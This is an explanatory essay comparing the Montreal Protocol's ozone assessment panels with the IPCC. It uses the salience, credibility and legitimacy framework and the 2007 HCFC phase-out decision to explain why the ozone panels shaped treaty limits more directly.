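# Why the ozone panels shaped decisions more directly than the IPCC, and which of their features would suit an AI assessment body

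## What the ozone panels and the IPCC are

The Montreal Protocol is the 1987 treaty under which governments agreed to cut their use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Three standing expert panels advise the parties (the governments bound by the treaty) on the state of the ozone layer, the harm caused by ozone loss, and substitutes for the chemicals. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), created in 1988, does comparable work on climate change. The ozone panels and the IPCC both draw on hundreds of scientists from many countries and have strong scientific reputations, but governments have turned the ozone panels' findings into binding rules far more readily than the IPCC's. The reasons for this difference have been of practical interest since August 2025, when the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel).

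### Assessments

An assessment is a formal, public effort to gather and judge existing knowledge in a form meant to be useful for decisions. Its authors sign a text that other experts have reviewed and any government can read, whereas a science adviser can give a minister a confidential opinion without showing the evidence for it.

An assessment also differs from new research. The IPCC (2024) explains in a fact sheet that it conducts no research and instead assesses published literature. Its authors use a fixed vocabulary to state how certain they are of each conclusion.

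Judging the evidence is the harder part of an assessment, and it can take the assessment somewhat beyond a summary of journals. The National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007), a review by the advisory arm of the US national academies, credits the leaders of the ozone science panel with getting often reluctant scientists to give joint judgements, even on points that went beyond the published literature. The ozone panel that deals with technology admits no observers to its meetings and shows its drafts only to members and people they designate, according to *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which houses the treaty's secretariat. The panel publishes its finished report, and anyone may send comments on it.

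### What the 1987 treaty required

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs most of the sun's short-wave ultraviolet radiation (UV-B), which causes sunburn and skin cancer and harms plants. Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928 to replace the hazardous gases then used in home refrigerators, and manufacturers later put them into air conditioners, foams, solvents and spray cans. UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Assessment Panels of the Montreal Protocol* (1999) describes how CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades to centuries and how sunlight in the stratosphere breaks them up, freeing their chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a small quantity can remove a great deal of ozone. Halons, bromine compounds used to fight fires, also destroy ozone, and bromine does so many times more effectively than chlorine.

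The chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs would thin the ozone layer. Over the next decade the US National Academy of Sciences, NASA, the British government, the European Commission and others each ran their own assessments. According to the National Research Council, none of these had the worldwide standing to support an international agreement. The efforts gradually merged, and in 1985 hundreds of scientists from many countries produced a single international assessment, which the Council regards as the scientific basis of the 1987 treaty. Governments were acting largely on a forecast, because in 1985 scientists could not yet clearly tell any loss due to CFCs from the ozone layer's natural variation, and the Antarctic ozone hole, reported that year, was still unexplained.

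The treaty contained figures and dates. The text in UNEP's *Article 2* measures everything against what each party produced and consumed in 1986:

- From the seventh month after the treaty took effect, no party could consume more CFCs than it had in 1986.
- From July 1993, the limit fell to 80 percent of the 1986 level.
- From July 1998, it fell to 50 percent.
- For halons there was only a freeze at the 1986 level, starting in the thirty-seventh month.

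The treaty set similar limits on production but allowed an extra 10 percent, later 15, partly so that producers could supply developing countries. It covered five CFCs but not other chlorine compounds that harm ozone, such as the solvent methyl chloroform.

Governments also wrote into the treaty a way to change these numbers. Under Article 2, the parties may decide, "based on the assessments" of their experts, to further reduce production or consumption of the listed chemicals. They must first try for consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as the countries in it account for at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals. The decision then binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after the official notice goes out. Adding a new chemical requires a separate procedure. If the panels found the cuts too small, the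 parties could therefore vote to change the numbers already in the treaty.

### The ozone panels

Article 6 of the treaty requires the parties to review the controls at least every four years, beginning in 1990, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene panels of experts at least a year before each review.

They started early. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) records that a working group meeting in The Hague on 17 and 18 October 1988 set up four panels, more than two months before the treaty came into force on 1 January 1989. The parties approved the arrangement at their first meeting, in Helsinki in May 1989. The panels covered atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. After the first round of reports, in 1990, the parties merged the last two, and there have been three ever since:

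- The **Scientific Assessment Panel** covers the condition of the ozone layer and the related atmospheric science, including the links between ozone and climate. For the first report, 136 scientists from 25 countries did the writing and reviewing.
- The **Environmental Effects Assessment Panel** covers what ozone loss does to health, crops, ecosystems and materials. It was the smallest of the scientific efforts at the start, with 48 scientists from 17 countries. One of its early estimates was that each 1 percent loss of ozone would raise the incidence of non-melanoma skin cancer by 3 percent.
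- The **Technology and Economic Assessment Panel** (TEAP) covers what can replace the controlled chemicals, how fast and at what cost. Beneath it sit committees for particular uses, such as refrigeration, foams and fire suppression. Their members come from industry as well as from government and universities.

TEAP has about 18 to 22 members, and its committees, now five, have about 20 each. The parties nominate and appoint TEAP's members for terms of up to four years, but the members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from governments or companies. The science panel leaves more to its chairs, who plan each report with a steering group of researchers and pick the authors. The scientists themselves then agree on the conclusions and finish the executive summary in a week-long meeting.

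All three panels produce a full report every four years. According to a timetable from NOAA, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, preparation of the science panel's current report runs from the choice of lead authors in 2024, through several drafts and two external reviews, to a meeting in Geneva in July 2026 that settled the executive summary. The full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

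Article 6 asks only for an update, and the National Research Council doubted that comprehensive science reports were still worthwhile, because it thought each new one added little for the effort it took. TEAP reports more often, issuing a progress report every year and answering specific questions that the parties put to it in formal decisions. Over the first decade, the three panels together produced 60 reports.

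### The IPCC

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and UNEP founded the IPCC in 1988, the same year the ozone panels began, when there was no climate treaty. According to the IPCC's own history, the UN General Assembly endorsed the new body that December and asked it for a comprehensive review of the science, the social and economic effects of climate change, and possible responses. The Assembly also wanted elements for "a possible future international convention on climate". The IPCC delivered its first report in 1990, and governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992.

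The IPCC remains a body of WMO and UNEP rather than of the climate convention. Its members are 195 governments, which meet in plenary sessions to settle its work programme and budget and elect a bureau of scientists to guide the work. The convention's parties use IPCC reports in their negotiations and can request particular ones, as they did with the 2018 special report on warming of 1.5°C, but they do not run the IPCC as the Montreal Protocol's parties run the ozone panels.

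Three working groups do the IPCC's main work. Working Group I assesses the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its impacts and how societies can adapt, and Working Group III ways to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Working Group III is the IPCC's closest equivalent to TEAP. Hundreds of scientists write the reports as unpaid volunteers, and thousands more review the drafts. A full assessment has a volume from each group and a synthesis report. Governments then approve the summaries, often after long arguments over wording, as the Swiss news agency AWP describes in *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten*.

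The IPCC calls its reports policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, meaning that they can set out the consequences of different choices but do not tell governments which to make. TEAP's terms of reference contain much the same rule. It gives technical recommendations when the parties ask for them, but it "does not recommend policy". Freedom to say what should be done therefore does not explain why the ozone panels had more effect.

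The two bodies do report on different schedules. Full IPCC assessments came out in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2013–14 and 2021–23, so a government that misses one may wait five to seven years for the next. No treaty article fixes the interval. Member governments agree each timetable among themselves, and they have not yet agreed one for the seventh assessment, which began in July 2023. Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026) reports that many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want the three main volumes by 2028, in time for the next collective review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya are among those that want longer, citing scientific rigour and the burden of review. In December 2026 the governments agreed a budget for 2027 and postponed the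 timetable decision to a March meeting in Singapore, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

### The two bodies side by side

| | Ozone panels | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | The parties to the Montreal Protocol, with UNEP as secretariat | WMO and UNEP |
| Who sets the task | The parties, through Article 6 and their later decisions | Member governments in plenary, sometimes at the request of the climate convention |
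| Who writes | Scientists; for TEAP, also experts from industry and government | Volunteer scientists |
| Who approves | The panels themselves | Governments approve the summaries |
| Rhythm of reports | Every four years; TEAP also reports yearly and on request | Every five to seven years, with special reports in between |
| Binding controls when work began | Yes, on five CFCs and on halons | No; the climate convention came four years later |

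The ozone panels and the IPCC have comparable scientific standing. The IPCC shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2007, and governments of all political leanings use its findings as a basis for negotiation. But few people would credit the IPCC with the kind of influence that the National Research Council found the ozone assessments had. The Council concluded that the science reports decisively influenced the policy debate, that TEAP's technical judgements substantially influenced decisions, and that the assessments had affected several revisions of the treaty.

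The contrast needs some qualification. One of the three ozone panels seems to have had very little effect, since the Council found no evidence that the substance of the environmental effects reports ever mattered in policy debates. The IPCC, for its part, claims in its history that every one of its assessments has fed directly into policymaking, and that the first played a decisive role in the creation of the climate convention. This is the organisation's own account, though the sequence of dates is consistent with it. But the influence it describes is on whether and how governments negotiated a new agreement, often years after the report. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could change a binding limit at one of their regular meetings in response to a panel's finding.

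The ozone panels probably had more direct influence in large part because they had controls to adjust and the IPCC had none, as the last row of the table shows. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the 1985 ozone assessment also came before any controls existed, and the Council credits it with helping to end ten years of deadlock. People who study assessments think a report needs relevance to the decision in hand and a process that the governments concerned consider fair, as well as scientific standing. The ozone panels may have been better designed to provide that relevance and fairness. They may also have had an easier problem, with fewer companies and countries to persuade.

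## What makes an assessment influential

The Global Environmental Assessment project, a research programme that published its main findings between 2002 and 2006, developed a widely used account of why governments act on some assessments and ignore others. Its leading members included William Clark of Harvard University, Ronald Mitchell and David Cash. The project's members found that governments often ignored believable expert information because it had little bearing on their decisions or because they thought the process behind it unfair. Scientists and scholars had traditionally concentrated on making such information believable.

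### Three judgements that users make

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, set out the attributes that they think information needs if anyone is to act on it:

- **Salience** is how relevant a user finds the information to a decision the user faces. Farmers want to know when the rains will come as well as how much will fall. Information also loses salience if it comes too early or too late, or if it describes a whole region when the user manages a single district.
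- **Credibility** is how far a user believes the information meets scientific and technical standards.
- **Legitimacy** is how far a user sees the process as fair and respectful of the interests and views concerned.

A simplified story in the same paper shows why each one matters. If one scientist advises one official, they mainly need to talk enough for the scientist to answer the official's actual question. If a second scientist gives conflicting advice, the official must decide whom to believe. Several officials with different interests will also care who chose the questions and whose concerns the experts considered. An international assessment involves many scientists and many governments, so it faces all three problems at once.

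Few officials can check an atmospheric model themselves, so they judge an assessment's credibility by whether scientists rather than interested parties seem to have decided the results, which experts took part, and whether the organisation has been right before. People who dislike the conclusions will point to any uncertainty or disagreement among the experts. Users judge legitimacy by who took part, who chose them, and how the experts wrote and checked the text. Governments have a particular reason to examine foreign work closely, because they suspect other governments of spreading information for their own advantage.

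All three attributes are therefore judgements by particular audiences, so the same document can do well with one audience and badly with another. Cash and colleagues give the example of a state geological survey's study of an aquifer, an underground layer of water-bearing rock. State officials may believe the study because the survey employs the state's best geologists and other experts have reviewed the work. Local landowners may doubt it because they think the geologists do not understand conditions on their land.

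An assessment can also lose influence when its audience changes. The US government's first national study of climate impacts came out during a change of administration. The officials who had requested it considered it relevant, but according to the National Research Council, some of their successors saw it as a political product of the previous government. People are also more willing to trust an assessment that others already trust.

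### Thresholds

Cash and colleagues claim that information affects decisions only if several audiences at once find it sufficiently salient, credible and legitimate. An audience that rates it below the threshold on any one attribute will probably disregard it, however high it scores on the other two. Passing all three thresholds does not guarantee influence. A government may consider an assessment relevant, sound and fair and still do nothing, for example because it has already committed to another course.

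Cash and colleagues say that the thresholds exist but give no values for them. They think the levels differ between issues and shift over time. In the US climate study, organisers first asked groups of people in each region what they wanted to know, which helped with salience and legitimacy. They then left the analysis to a narrower group of experts, which helped with credibility.

The project's standard example of a failure is the Global Biodiversity Assessment, published in 1995. UNEP organised it to provide a scientific foundation for the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that opened for signature in 1992. The assessment was intended mainly for the countries that had joined the treaty, but they largely ignored it and never formally accepted it or made it part of their work.

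A lack of credibility was probably not the problem. About 1,100 scientists and other experts prepared or reviewed the text. The organisers followed the IPCC's procedures for choosing experts and used only peer-reviewed information. The National Research Council found that scientists valued the assessment as an extensive review of what they knew.

Salience was much weaker. The treaty's members had little interest in the questions the assessors asked. The assessment contained no policy analysis and described biodiversity globally, although countries must carry out most of the treaty's measures nationally or regionally. The organisers did not involve the members during the work and delivered the reports to them at the end. They printed 2,000 copies of the main report and 4,000 of a 56-page summary for policymakers. They put nothing on the web, and a planned popular version never appeared.

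Cash and colleagues use the case to illustrate a lack of salience, and these details support that reading. The assessment also lacked legitimacy. The treaty's members had never asked for it, which the National Research Council considers its most serious flaw. Experts in developing countries complained that it neglected their concerns, such as patents held in rich countries on basmati rice and neem tree products. A shortage of money also limited meetings and staff.

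The assessment had so many faults that it is hard to know which mattered most. The treaty's members might have ignored even a much more relevant report if they had still had no part in commissioning it. The case is good evidence that credibility is not enough to make an assessment influential, but weaker evidence that the main problem was a lack of salience.

### How the attributes affect each other

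An assessment's organisers cannot simply maximise all three attributes, because a measure that strengthens one may weaken another. Cash and colleagues describe how this can happen with each pair.

Officials who take part in an assessment can make it more salient by steering the experts towards questions that matter for policy, but it may then lose credibility because outsiders suspect political bias. Keeping officials out avoids this suspicion, but the experts may then answer questions that nobody in government is asking. International crop research had a similar problem when plant breeders kept farmers out of their programmes, fearing that they could not otherwise standardise their field trials. Other scientists respected the work, but the new varieties did not suit local conditions and lacked qualities that farmers wanted, such as taste and storage life.

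*Credibility and legitimacy.* Organisers can protect an assessment's scientific reputation by admitting only established experts, but those left out, such as sceptics and less mainstream researchers, may consider the process unfair. This was one problem in the early IPCC, where participants from developing countries objected to how few of their scientists took part. If organisers instead widen the membership to be fair, some users may think they chose members for political reasons and trust the findings less.

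*Salience and legitimacy.* Including more decision makers may make the questions more relevant, but existing participants may not accept some of the newcomers. A wider membership may also change the subject. If negotiators want to know how fast they can phase out one solvent, and the organisers, to be fair to everyone, also take up all of countries' other concerns about chemicals, the result may be fairer but less useful to the negotiators.

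Some measures raise several attributes at once. The Pacific ENSO Applications Center, founded in 1994, forecasts the effects of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that changes rainfall, for Hawaii, Guam and other islands with ties to the United States. Local water managers tell its scientists what information they need and supply their own rainfall and river data, so the forecasts can cover particular rivers or one side of an island. The managers find these forecasts relevant, and trust them more because they recognise the places and the data. They regard the process as fair because everyone centrally concerned takes part. In southern Africa, where no organisation played this role, farmers often got forecasts late and did not know how to interpret them.

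Wider participation therefore did damage in some of these examples and helped in others. Cash and colleagues argue that the effect depends on what each group does, and they illustrate this with a project in southwest Nebraska, where farmers were using up the groundwater. Farmers and state officials chose the questions, such as what would happen if the authorities capped pumping or if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Scientists from the US Geological Survey and the state university built the computer model and submitted it to peer review. Two local officials acted as go-betweens. Both answered to locally elected boards, but one also had to follow state regulations and the other was accountable to the university. Each side therefore had some influence over the go-betweens, and users shaped the questions but not the results.

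The Arctic Climate Impact Assessment, a study for the eight countries with Arctic territory, divided the work in a similar way. According to the National Research Council, decision makers helped frame the questions at the start and commented on the policy recommendations at the end, but they could not change the scientific conclusions. The scientists did not have the same control over the recommendations.

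An organisation that manages relations between experts and users in this way is called a boundary organisation. *Information as Influence* (Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, 2002) identifies three kinds of rule that institutions can use to reach the thresholds and balance the attributes: rules about who takes part, how to frame the problem, and what the assessment covers.

### What counts as influence

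The project's members at first considered an assessment influential only if it led governments and others to adopt policies or behaviour that they would not otherwise have adopted. In *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, the opening chapter of the project's 2006 book, Clark, Mitchell and Cash explain why they abandoned this definition. Causes in global environmental problems often work indirectly and slowly, so a researcher who looks only for new policies will miss much of what happens.

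They looked instead for changes in an "issue domain", a term from political science for the arena in which people with different beliefs and preferences try to deal with a shared concern. An issue domain includes:

- the participants, with their goals, interests, beliefs, strategies and resources;
- the institutions that help or restrict them;
- the way they frame and discuss the issue, and what is on the agenda;
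- their existing policies and behaviour.

A researcher compares the issue domain before and after an assessment, then tries to separate the assessment's effects from other changes over the same period, such as new technology or growing public attention. In Susanne Moser's case study in the book, projections of sea-level rise had little direct effect on how Maine and Hawaii managed their coasts. But they contributed to longer-term changes in how both states dealt with the issue, which the wider definition can capture.

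The wider definition narrows the gap between the ozone panels and the IPCC, because it counts what governments discuss as well as the binding rules they change, and the National Research Council credits the IPCC with substantial influence over policy debates. But the definition excludes few large assessments, since almost all of them change their issue domain in some way. Even the Global Biodiversity Assessment linked experts around the world and helped later organisers avoid its mistakes. Asking what kind of influence an assessment had, and with whom, is therefore more useful than asking whether it had any.

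At first, the project's members expected the contents of reports, and the links between experts and users, to explain most of the differences in influence. About halfway through, they reviewed their cases and decided that in almost every one the report was the wrong thing to study. They came to see an assessment as a social process in which scientists, officials and others gather data, argue, explain and learn from each other, both before and after publication. These exchanges determine how people respond to the finished report, and they also change minds directly, because participants may have absorbed the findings before publication.

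Liliana Andonova's chapter in the same book supports this view. People in Poland and Bulgaria responded differently to assessments that the European Union and the World Bank had commissioned, and she traces the difference to how the assessors worked, from collecting data to writing the final reports. Clark and colleagues' first piece of advice to practitioners is to focus on the process rather than the report. The organisers of the Arctic assessment, who had the project's earlier findings to draw on, spent about two years agreeing its goals with governments and indigenous peoples' organisations before the work began.

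### The evidence

The project's members worked inductively from case studies. In the first round, they looked at assessments that seemed to have had much or little influence and tried to work out why. This round produced the three attributes and the emphasis on process. In the second round, they returned to their cases to examine these ideas more closely and added cases on local decisions. Clark and colleagues say they wanted to explore propositions and leave hypothesis testing to others. They also distinguish conclusions that most of the cases support, such as the finding that influence differs between audiences, from those that rest on one or two cases and may be accidents of those cases, such as the idea that assessors learn to do better over time.

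This evidence calls for caution because the researchers developed their ideas from many of the same cases they then used to support them. They also knew from the start which assessments had succeeded, which may have affected how salient or fair they judged each one to be.

The cases also differ from the Montreal Protocol. None of the nine case studies in the 2006 book deals mainly with the ozone panels, and several are not about global assessments. The 2002 paper, which describes the thresholds and tensions most fully, relies on cases about American groundwater, El Niño forecasts, crop breeding and North Atlantic fisheries. Its lessons may carry over to treaty negotiations, but governments bargaining over binding limits have stronger reasons to distrust each other than farmers who share an aquifer.

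Some of the case studies also attribute much of an assessment's influence to circumstances rather than design. Stacy VanDeveer found that acid rain assessments gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe mainly because of political changes there, rather than changes in the assessments. An assessment that fails in one decade may therefore succeed in the next with much the same design.

The National Research Council's 2007 review is the other main body of evidence, and it does cover the ozone panels. The US agencies that ran the government's Climate Change Science Program wanted advice on their own future assessments. The Council's committee did not attempt a complete survey. It chose eight assessments that had similar aims to the programme's and had left enough information to study:

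- The ozone assessments, the IPCC, the Global Biodiversity Assessment and the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, which examined how environmental change affects the benefits people get from nature. These were the largest and best-known global efforts.
- The US national study of climate impacts and a planned series of 21 reports by the Climate Change Science Program. The agencies paying for the review had produced these themselves.
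- The Arctic Climate Impact Assessment, because it covered one region and its organisers had tried to learn from earlier assessments.
- A German parliamentary body, the Enquete Kommission on protecting the atmosphere, because it brought scientists and policymakers together and so linked the two in a different way from the rest.

For each assessment, the committee described the purpose, the political setting and the main design choices, such as funding, timetable and review. It found strengths and weaknesses in every case. It then drew up eleven elements of an effective assessment, among them a clear mandate, enough money, a timetable that suits decision makers, and independent review. The committee claimed only that these elements make it more likely that users will find an assessment salient, credible and legitimate.

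The Council's review is closer to the ozone panels than anything in the project's book, but it is not an independent test of the framework. The committee started from the three attributes and cited several of the project's own researchers. It also chose its cases and drew its lessons with American decision makers in mind. The eight assessments differ in subject, size, budget and political setting, so they cannot show what any single design choice contributed.

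### Criticisms and revisions

Heink, Marquard and colleagues (2015), in *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces*, call the three concepts "hazy" and point out that people use them with a variety of meanings. ("Relevance" is the usual substitute for "salience" in this later work.)

The definitions of credibility and legitimacy do seem to overlap. According to Cash and colleagues, an assessment loses credibility if users think that interests rather than science decided the results, and it loses legitimacy if they think the process was biased. The same complaint can easily be about both. Before the cod stocks off Newfoundland collapsed, official estimates used catch data from the offshore fleet but had no way to include the falling catches that inshore fishermen were seeing. Cash and colleagues classify the fishermen's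 complaint as mainly about legitimacy, because the process was unfair to them, but it was equally a complaint that the scientists had left out good evidence and might be wrong. The Canadian government later opened the process to more people, and early interviews suggested that this improved both credibility and legitimacy.

A more serious difficulty is that researchers may infer the attributes from the outcome, because nobody can observe a threshold directly. If a researcher decides that an assessment must have lacked salience because governments ignored it, the framework will explain any failure after the event. It can also explain why users ignored an assessment they had rated highly, since passing the thresholds does not guarantee influence. To test the framework properly, researchers would have to ask the intended users to rate an assessment before anyone knew what they would do with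 it, and then compare the ratings with their decisions. The project did not design its case studies for this.

Some critics doubt that the three attributes are what users care about. *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)* draws on more than seventy interviews with urban water policymakers. It concludes that the three attributes mostly reflect scientists' views and proposes applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility instead.

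Part of this disagreement is about labels, since Cash and colleagues already count timing and usefulness for a decision as aspects of salience. The larger difference is that none of the four new criteria corresponds closely to legitimacy. The choice of interviewees may explain this. City water managers have less reason than governments negotiating a treaty to ask whether a rival state has shaped the evidence, so the result probably applies less to the ozone panels and the IPCC than to domestic policy.

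Hansson and Polk (2018), in *Assessing the impact of transdisciplinary research*, examined whether the three attributes help to connect the way researchers work with the effects of their research. They concluded that the attributes provide useful insights but are inadequate for evaluating impact. Defenders of the framework value it mainly as a way of understanding what different people expect from experts. The attributes seem to provide a good list of questions to ask about an assessment, but not a theory that predicts which assessments will succeed.

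Researchers who want to improve the framework have mostly kept the three attributes and worked on how they interact. Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues (2014) critically examined the trade-offs between the attributes in *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy*. Sarkki, Tinch and colleagues (2015) proposed iterativity as a fourth attribute in *Adding ‘iterativity’ to the credibility, relevance, legitimacy*, arguing that contact between scientists and policymakers is usually continuous and changes over time. Heink, who had called the original concepts hazy, co-wrote the 2015 paper.

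Clark and colleagues had already advised assessors to build influence gradually, but they had not made repetition a separate attribute. The addition suits the ozone panels and the IPCC better than it suits a single study like the Global Biodiversity Assessment. The panels and the IPCC report to the same governments every few years, and readers of each new report remember whether the last one answered their questions and whether its forecasts came true.

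## Who asks the questions, and when the answers arrive

An assessment is more likely to bear on a decision if the people making the decision chose the question and the deadline. The parties to the Montreal Protocol choose both. They meet every year and have the power to change the treaty's limits. They can send a question to their experts at one meeting and have the answer before the next. The IPCC's member governments also decide what it studies, but they settle the outline of a report years before it appears. They must then take the findings to another body, such as the climate convention or their own parliaments, to get a decision.

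### The ozone review cycle

Reviews every four years under Article 6 set the dates of the assessment cycle. The first cycle took about twenty months. The panels began work after the meeting in The Hague in October 1988, and by July 1989 UNEP had a draft synthesis of their findings. The panels found that chlorine in the atmosphere would at least double during the next century even if every country obeyed the 1987 treaty, and that industry could cut its use of the five controlled CFCs by 95 to 98 percent by 2000. A working group of the parties met in Nairobi that August to combine the reports and recommend changes to the treaty. In London in June 1990 the parties tightened the limits and extended them to ten more CFCs, as well as carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, according to the treaty history in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007).

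For each round of reports, the parties write terms of reference, a list of subjects that each panel must cover. At their 2007 meeting they settled the list for the 2010 reports. A small group from the United States, the European Community, Australia and Canada revised the draft, and other countries then asked for changes. Micronesia, for example, wanted an explicit reference to climate change. The parties asked the science panel to cover the ozone hole, the concentrations of controlled chemicals and the links with climate, and to report any other threats to the ozone layer. They set a deadline of the end of 2010 so that the working group and the annual meeting could use the reports in 2011.

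The experts also have some say in the questions. The National Research Council found that the panels identified the key policy questions through dialogue with the parties, and that panel leaders had unusual authority over what their reports covered. A general instruction such as "other threats" also lets scientists raise a problem that no government has noticed.

Four years is a long time to wait for the answer to a practical question, so the parties also make decision requests, which set a date for the answer. For example, two of the five volumes of TEAP (2018) were finished in March 2018 and answered questions that the parties had asked the previous November. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, treats these repeated requests as one measure of how much the parties valued TEAP's work.

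Some requests recur every year. Developed countries had to stop using methyl bromide, a fumigant, by 2005, except for critical uses with no workable alternative. Countries apply for exemptions, a TEAP committee recommends an amount, and the parties decide, sometimes departing from the committee's figure. In 2006 every country that challenged the committee's recommendations received more than it had advised for some uses. In 2007 the parties granted the largest users less than the committee had recommended, and total exemptions fell from around 7,500 tonnes for 2008 to 4,400 tonnes for 2009.

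Experts usually present their answers first to the Open-ended Working Group, a meeting of the parties held some months before the annual one. Governments can question them there and prepare their positions. At the annual meeting, the parties can act on the findings by adopting an adjustment, a change to existing limits that takes effect without each country ratifying it.

Ratification can be slow. By September 2007, 186 of the treaty's 191 parties had ratified the 1990 amendment, 157 the 1997 amendment, and only 132 the 1999 amendment. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, but the parties can then tighten its limits by adjustment. They had done this in several rounds before 2007, according to UNEP's list of adjustment decisions.

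### The HCFC request of 2006

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) are substitutes for CFCs that do less harm to the ozone layer, though they still damage it and are strong greenhouse gases. Governments always intended them to be temporary. Under the rules in force in 2006, developed countries had to stop using them by 2030, and developing countries had to freeze their use in 2016 and stop by 2040. Use was growing quickly in developing countries, mainly in refrigeration and air conditioning. The science panel had also just estimated that the ozone layer would recover 10 to 15 years later than previously thought.

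At their meeting in New Delhi, from 30 October to 3 November 2006, the parties asked TEAP for two things in UNEP's *Decision XVIII/12*. The first was further study of a list of measures for reducing emissions, with a focus on HCFCs, covering "timing, feasibility and environmental benefits". The second was a study of future supply and demand, including the effect of the Clean Development Mechanism. This scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, let projects in developing countries earn saleable credits for cutting emissions. Factories making HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product, and some governments suspected that the money was encouraging the factories to make more HCFC-22. The parties wanted findings for the working group in mid-2007 and a final report for that year's annual meeting.

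TEAP chose a task force of 17 experts in March 2007, 14 of them from TEAP itself or its committees. TEAP had little time and was still working on its four-yearly assessment, so the working group received only a slide presentation of preliminary findings. The *Report of the Task Force on HCFC Issues* (2007) came out in August, about a month before the annual meeting.

The task force compared three faster schedules for developing countries. It measured the ozone benefit in ODP tonnes, which weight each tonne of a chemical by its power to destroy ozone. The table shows the scenarios alongside the old rules and the schedule the parties adopted in September.

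| Schedule for developing countries | Freeze | Cuts before the end date | End date | Ozone benefit from refrigeration by 2050 (ODP tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 2016 | None | 2040 | Starting point for comparison |
| TEAP scenario 1 | 2015 | Steady from 2021 | 2030 | About 348,000 |
| TEAP scenario 2 | 2015 | Steady from 2016 | 2025 | About 468,000 |
| TEAP scenario 3 | 2012 | None | 2040 | About 75,000 |
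| Adopted in 2007 | 2013 | 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020, 67.5% by 2025 | 2030 | Not among the scenarios TEAP studied |

These estimates depended on how fast demand would grow. TEAP assumed that demand in developing countries would rise by a factor of 1.78 between 2005 and 2015. This was the lowest forecast it had, but TEAP used it because only that source covered every region and use in enough detail. With a factor of 2.5, the benefit of scenario 2 rose by 44 percent. TEAP estimated that a faster phase-out could bring the ozone layer's recovery forward by up to 3.3 years. Adding every other feasible measure, such as plugging leaks and recovering chemicals from old equipment, could bring it forward by 7.1 years.

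### What the parties adopted

The parties met in Montreal from 17 to 21 September 2007 with six proposals for a faster phase-out. The United States, Micronesia, Mauritius and Mauritania each submitted one, Argentina and Brazil submitted one jointly, and so did Iceland, Norway and Switzerland. A closed group negotiated all week and reached a compromise on the Friday evening. The schedule in UNEP's *Decision XIX/6* has the same end date for developing countries as TEAP's scenario 1, but earlier cuts. Scenario 1 would have cut use by roughly half by 2025, while the parties agreed to cut it by 67.5 percent.

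They also changed the baseline for the percentages to the average of each country's 2009 and 2010 levels, which were still in the future in September 2007. The United States had suggested 2008 and 2009. Many developing countries wanted 2009 and 2010 or later, since a later baseline gave a growing industry a higher starting point. They got 2009 and 2010 in return for larger cuts.

TEAP's three scenarios did not cover developed countries, but the parties also moved those countries' end date from 2030 to 2020. This changed the consumption limits little, because the treaty already required developed countries to cut consumption by 99.5 percent in 2020 and to use the remaining 0.5 percent only for servicing existing equipment, an allowance the parties kept until 2030. The production limits changed more, because the old rules had frozen production but not reduced it.

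Other parts of the deal reflect TEAP's warnings more closely. TEAP had pointed out that refrigerators and air conditioners already in use would need HCFCs for years, and the parties let developing countries use an average of 2.5 percent of the baseline for servicing between 2030 and 2040. It had also identified specialist uses with no good substitute, and the parties agreed to consider exemptions at set dates. But they did not adopt a separate schedule for each industry, which TEAP had suggested as a workable alternative because costs and benefits varied so much between uses.

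The parties could do little with TEAP's answer about the Clean Development Mechanism. TEAP found that the credits could be worth up to ten times the cost of destroying the HFC-23 and, at expected carbon prices, would be worth more than the HCFC-22 itself. But it saw no simple remedy, because commitments under the scheme would last at least seven more years. The European Community, India and Indonesia thought the climate convention was the proper place to deal with the phase-out's effect on global warming. The September decision does not mention the scheme.

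According to the adjustment's legal text in UNEP's *Annex III* (2007), the parties acted "on the basis of assessments made pursuant to Article 6". EFCTC (2007), a European industry group, expected the new limits to take effect before June 2008. The agreement came less than eleven months after the request.

The idea probably did not come from TEAP's report. The treaty's secretariat must circulate proposed adjustments at least six months before the meeting that votes on them, so the governments had written their proposals before TEAP presented even its slides. Earth Negotiations Bulletin attributes the agreement to several interests that happened to coincide. Developing countries wanted continued funding from the Multilateral Fund, which pays their costs of complying with the treaty, and the United States wanted to act on climate change outside the climate convention. China, the largest producer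 and previously the main opponent, obtained commitments on funding and access to substitutes.

TEAP estimated the benefits and showed that much of the phase-out was technically possible. This mattered because governments still disagreed about what was possible. Kuwait called a faster phase-out unrealistic, given Asia's growing cities and the lack of substitutes, while the European Community said that alternatives existed for most uses.

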